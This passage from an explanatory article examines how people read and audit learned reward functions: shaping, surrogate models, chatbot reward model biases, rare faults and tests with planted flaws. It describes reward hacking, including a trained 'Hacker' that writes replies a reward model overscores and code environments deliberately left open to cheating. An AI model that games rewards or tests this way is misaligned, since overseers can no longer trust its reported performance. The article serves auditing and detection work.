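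When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout reward's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest reward's output became much noisier. They then trained agents with and without the score on the screen.

| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
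| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest reward did best after losing the feature it relied on. The Breakout reward attended to the right object and gave the right outputs at the right times, yet it trained much weaker agents than the true reward did. Each percentage is a single figure without an error margin, so the differences may be due to chance. Hiding the score also nearly halved the return of the Seaquest agent trained on the true reward, so either that agent had been using the display or training runs vary a lot. But the results do show that a reward's output can change greatly without ruining the agent, and that a reward with plausible outputs can still train a weak agent.

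These experiments date from 2020 and used small networks trained on exact labels. Reward models for chatbots are far larger and learn from human comparisons, but they also rely on shortcuts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five recent reward models and finds that they still have biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. It also identifies new biases towards answers in certain positions and towards the writing style of particular language models. A simple linear correction inside the network is enough to correct the biases related to length, position and overconfidence, but not those related to agreement or style.

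*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. On questions about politics, the model tended to give higher scores to replies with three spaces between words. On questions about made-up events, adding invented details to a reply raised its score by 2.5 on average, equivalent to predicting that people would choose the invented version 93% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose that version only 16% of the time.

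Can simplification prevent a reader from being misled in these ways? Someone who reads the simplified reward knows what the original favours if four conditions hold:

- The two reward functions are equivalent.
- The equivalence covers the way the agent will be trained.
- The display includes the transitions that matter.
- The reader can work out behaviour from the rewards for single steps.

### Is the simplified reward equivalent to the original?

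A reward simplified by potential shaping favours the same behaviour as the learned reward, as long as the potential is 0 in final states. A poor choice of potential only makes the simplified reward harder to read.

A surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the reward function, has no such guarantee. For example, the decision tree matched 98% of the variation in a disguised corridor reward but favoured the opposite policy.

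Some surrogates are useful even though they aren't equivalent to the learned reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from a chatbot's behaviour without access to the reward model that trained it. For each prompt, the method takes one reply from the trained chatbot and several from the version before training, and trains a network to score the trained chatbot's reply highest. A sparse autoencoder then splits each score into contributions from separate features.

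The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, and chatbots trained on them won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the originals. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and claim only to explain how training changed the chatbot. That is enough for someone who wants to know what a finished chatbot learned, but not for someone checking a reward model before training a chatbot with it, because behaviour can't reveal a fault that has not yet influenced any chatbot.

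### Does the equivalence cover the agent's training?

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but training may not find a best policy. For example, one agent learned to fetch a key only when trained on the shaped version of a sparse reward.

Time limits cause another problem. Engineers often cut training episodes after a fixed number of steps, and some algorithms count no reward after that point. Shaping then adds to the return the potential of whichever state the agent ends in.

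If someone disguises the corridor's prize with the potentials (10, 5, 0), which fall towards the right, the rewards for 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 and 3→2 become −5.5, 4, −4 and 4.5. Preprocessing can turn these back into a single reward of 1 for moving from 2 to 3, and an inspector will expect the agent to go right. But if the agent starts in state 2 and trains on the disguised reward in nine-step episodes, always going left is the best policy among those that don't depend on the time step. It returns −1.13, while always going right returns −1.57. With 11-step episodes, always going right returns −1.22, which is better than the −1.86 for always going left.

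The effect shrinks as episodes get longer, but only slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 200 steps, 13% of the final potential remains. An engineer can avoid this with an algorithm that estimates the return after the episode is cut off. Otherwise, the inspector should include the time in the state and allow only potentials that reach 0 when time runs out. Some shaping also remains if the discount factor changes, so the inspector has to know how the agent will be trained before simplifying its reward.

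### Does the display include the transitions that matter?

A reward curve along an expert's path omits everything the expert avoids. An agent that searches for high reward may seek out what was omitted, such as the random pixels to which one CoinRun network assigned a value of 70.5.

Showing every possible transition does not always reveal what a learned reward favours. In CoinFlipGoal, the learned reward closely matches the true one throughout normal play. A complete heat map would therefore show a reward at the goal and none elsewhere, and preprocessing would not change it. The learned reward follows the wrong rule, but that rule gives different results only on images that the environment never produces, such as one with two goal blocks.

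A fault can be too rare to find by sampling. *HERALD* (2026) examines rewards for language models that look up evidence and cite it. In its training runs, a check added to catch broken evidence trails took effect in only 18 of 58,368 trajectories. An inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one case. *HERALD* therefore audits the reward before training, by changing the structure of an answer to the same question and comparing the rewards of the two versions.

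Another approach trains a program to find the faults. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" to write replies that a fixed reward model scores too highly, and an "Auditor" to recognise such replies from the reward model's internal values. Someone reading a reward would benefit from seeing the Hacker's replies as well as the expert's.

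The choice of ordinary examples matters too. When Wang and colleagues added lists to replies, the average score rose by only 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 for requests for everyday how-to guides. An inspector who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that lists did not affect the reward model's score.

A wide search can also find faults that never affect an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so unlike what it normally writes. Triple spaces may be an example. They still consider the wider search worthwhile because it is hard to predict which biases a chatbot will learn in training.

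### Can a reader predict behaviour from single rewards?

A reader may see every reward correctly and still misjudge what the agent will do. Michaud and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes every output without affecting behaviour. They also note that swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the policy a lot, even though the picture of the rewards looks almost the same.

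Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car for which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward function ranks driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. With a 10% chance of crashing, for example, driving has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Most people would rather stay parked at that risk, but few would notice the problem from the three returns alone, because it looks sensible for a crash to be five times as bad as a safe trip is good.

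Distance can mislead in the same way. A grid might have one prize worth 1 and another worth 2, where collecting either ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the agent should take the larger prize if it is six steps further away than the smaller one, because 2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06. If it is seven steps further away, the same calculation gives 0.96, and the agent should take the smaller prize. Heat maps of the reward in these two cases would look almost identical.

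In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, even experienced readers misjudged what a reward favoured. Users can edit the reward for falling into a pit on a grid, and ending up in a pit is the best policy only if that reward exceeds 7.774. With the reward set to 20, the agent headed for the nearest pit in all ten training runs, which that reward favours. In another setting the agent's behaviour looked the same, and the tool's creators at first blamed the reward again, although it did not make the pit the best choice. They could tell the two cases apart only by computing the best policy exactly.

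When options nearly tie under the learned reward, the agent loses little of that reward whichever one it takes. The choice may still matter to the inspector if the options differ in something the learned reward ignores.

Shaping the reward with the best achievable return from each state makes every best action earn 0 on average and every other action earn less, so the reader can identify the best actions without planning ahead. But the result is a list of good and bad actions, and the reader can usually learn more about the goal from the sparse form.

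### Reading too much into one form

The prize and the prohibition, two of the corridor's tied forms, express the same objective, but the prize suggests an agent that seeks the right and the prohibition suggests one that avoids the left. Both forms make a trip to the right from state 2 worth 1 more than a trip to the left, and that is the only fact about the two directions that they share.

The difference in wording can lead to a wrong prediction when the agent's options change. Suppose the agent can now also wait in state 2, and the learned reward, in its prize form, gives 0 for waiting. Waiting for ever then returns 0, the same as always going left. To turn the prize into the prohibition, the potential of state 2 has to be 5.26, so the reward for waiting becomes

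0 + 0.9 × 5.26 − 5.26 = −0.53.

Waiting forever now returns −5.26, again the same as always going left. But a person who had seen only the four original moves, in the prohibition form, would probably assume that waiting earns 0 and so conclude that it is as good as going right. To avoid this mistake, the inspector has to evaluate the learned reward on the new move and apply the same shaping to it.

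Statements about which state the agent likes best are unreliable for a similar reason. Under the prize, the best return is 5.26 from state 2 and 4.74 from state 1, so state 2 looks like a better place to start. Under the prohibition, both returns are 0. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if two options have different distributions of starting states, some potential can reverse their order. Only comparisons between options with the same distribution of starting states hold for the whole equivalence class.

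### Noisy pictures and tidy ones

If clutter remains after a thorough search, the learned reward has no tidy equivalent by the chosen measure of simplicity. Jenner and Gleave also ran their search on disguised true rewards, which helped them rule out a failed search in the grid environments, though less firmly in the car environment. To call the clutter an error, an inspector also needs to know that the intended objective has a tidy form. Jenner and Gleave knew this because they had chosen the true rewards, but nobody knows it when the data come from people. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand, and a household robot's owner may well have dozens of small preferences that look like noise on a map.

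Training a second reward function on new data from the same people would help separate their preferences from errors in the learned reward. Preferences should appear in both functions, while random errors should not. Systematic errors could still appear in both.

A simple picture is weak evidence that the goal is right, because the simplicity cost doesn't depend on the intended task. In the corridor, a reward for going left has the same simplicity cost as a reward for going right. A reader who knows the intended task will notice if the reward favours the wrong direction. The CoinFlipGoal reward is more dangerous because its picture is both simple and correct for the environment shown. Michaud and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can create a false sense of security, and a method designed to produce simple pictures carries at least as much of that risk.

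### Ways to check a reading

Showing several simplified forms, as Jenner and Gleave suggest, helps keep people from reading too much into any one of them. Someone who sees the prize next to the prohibition is less likely to think that the agent seeks or avoids anything in particular. But a feature that several forms share may not be common to every form in the class. The prize, the prohibition and their mixtures all give 0 for the two moves back into state 2, whereas the smooth form gives 0.526 for one of those moves.

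An inspector can instead display quantities that shaping cannot change. The corridor has one, the difference between the two round trips. A 10-by-10 grid with 460 possible transitions and 100 potentials has 360 independent ones, too many to read. It would be more practical to show only the long-run loss from taking the second-best action in each state, which also shows where a small error could change the agent's choice. For chatbots, the natural quantity is the gap in score between two replies to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues average such gaps to measure a bias, so their results do not depend on which equivalent form of the reward model they test.

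Showing a single reward also hides how uncertain it is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution of rewards from pairs of replies, one from a chatbot trained to be less toxic and one from the version before training. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, and a wide spread in the weights means that many rewards fit the data. They add data in rounds and take a shrinking spread as evidence that the ambiguity is falling. But in their model, once each fit has converged, the spread must shrink as data is added, whichever reply wins each comparison. The spread therefore reflects how much data the auditor has used and does not show that the reward has the right form. Their test with irrelevant keywords is more informative, because a sound reward model should become less certain when a keyword is inserted, while one that has learned a shortcut becomes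 too confident.

Bou and colleagues also recommend training one chatbot on the inferred reward and comparing it with another trained on the true reward. They compare the average reward during training, the distance from the starting model and the share of toxic replies. In practice nobody has the true reward, but an inspector can write down a prediction from the simplified reward, train an agent on the original learned reward and check whether the prediction holds. If it fails, either the inspector misread the reward or training did not optimise it well. If it holds, that is weak evidence about other environments, since the CoinFlipGoal reward would have passed this test in both grids. The inspector should therefore choose environments where the suspected rule and the intended rule lead to different behaviour, such as a grid with an object that removes the goals.

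### Tests with planted flaws

The most direct test of an inspection method is to plant a flaw in a reward and see whether someone unaware of the flaw can find it. Several recent tests do this with automated tools.

Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model, favouring replies that open with a word such as "Sure", replies with section headings and replies with lists. They raised the model's scores for replies with the chosen feature, lowered the scores for such replies in a second copy that acted as judge, and added random noise to both. They then gave a language model sample replies with their scores and asked it to propose features that might explain the scores, without mentioning reward model biases in its instructions.

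The first stage of the search often identified the right feature even when the planted effect was small compared with the noise. How often the feature occurred in the samples mattered more than the size of the effect. The success rate was highest when a fair share of replies fell on each side, with and without the feature, and low when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each measurement used only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test did not cover the later stages of the search.

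Later stages can find features that are missing from the samples. The triple spaces came from a search that began with a typing error in one reply. The language model first proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors", which the reward model scored lower. It then tried repeated words, extra spaces and finally triple spaces. Across 20 topics, the full search produced 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B, and ten held up on new prompts. Nobody knows how many biases the search missed, which is why planted flaws are useful. Some of the ten are open to dispute. One is a suggestion that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice.

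*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus for particular wording, formatting, tone or self-praise to a reward, then trains a language model on it. It estimates the training step at which each bias takes hold, which gives a known answer for testing detection tools. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists several collections of programming tasks, including ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, whose designers deliberately included opportunities to cheat. Their rewards come from software tests rather than human data, but an inspector could practise on them.

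*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests its explanations without a planted flaw, by adding or removing the feature that each one names and checking whether the score changes as expected. It identified six possible biases in one reward model from 50 pairs of replies. Retraining three reward models on data designed to counter such biases improved their results on two tests of bias. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but it cannot show what they left out.

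None of these tests requires people to find a planted flaw by reading a simplified reward. Scoring such a test would take some care, as the corridor example shows. If someone plants the bonus of 2 for moving from 1 to 2, preprocessing can reduce the result to a single reward of 0.8 for moving from 2 to 1. A reader can see from this that the agent will go left, but cannot tell where the bonus was, because a bonus of 1.8 for moving from 2 to 1 would have led to the same simplified reward. A fair test would therefore score readers on predicting what the agent will do, not on identifying which number was changed.
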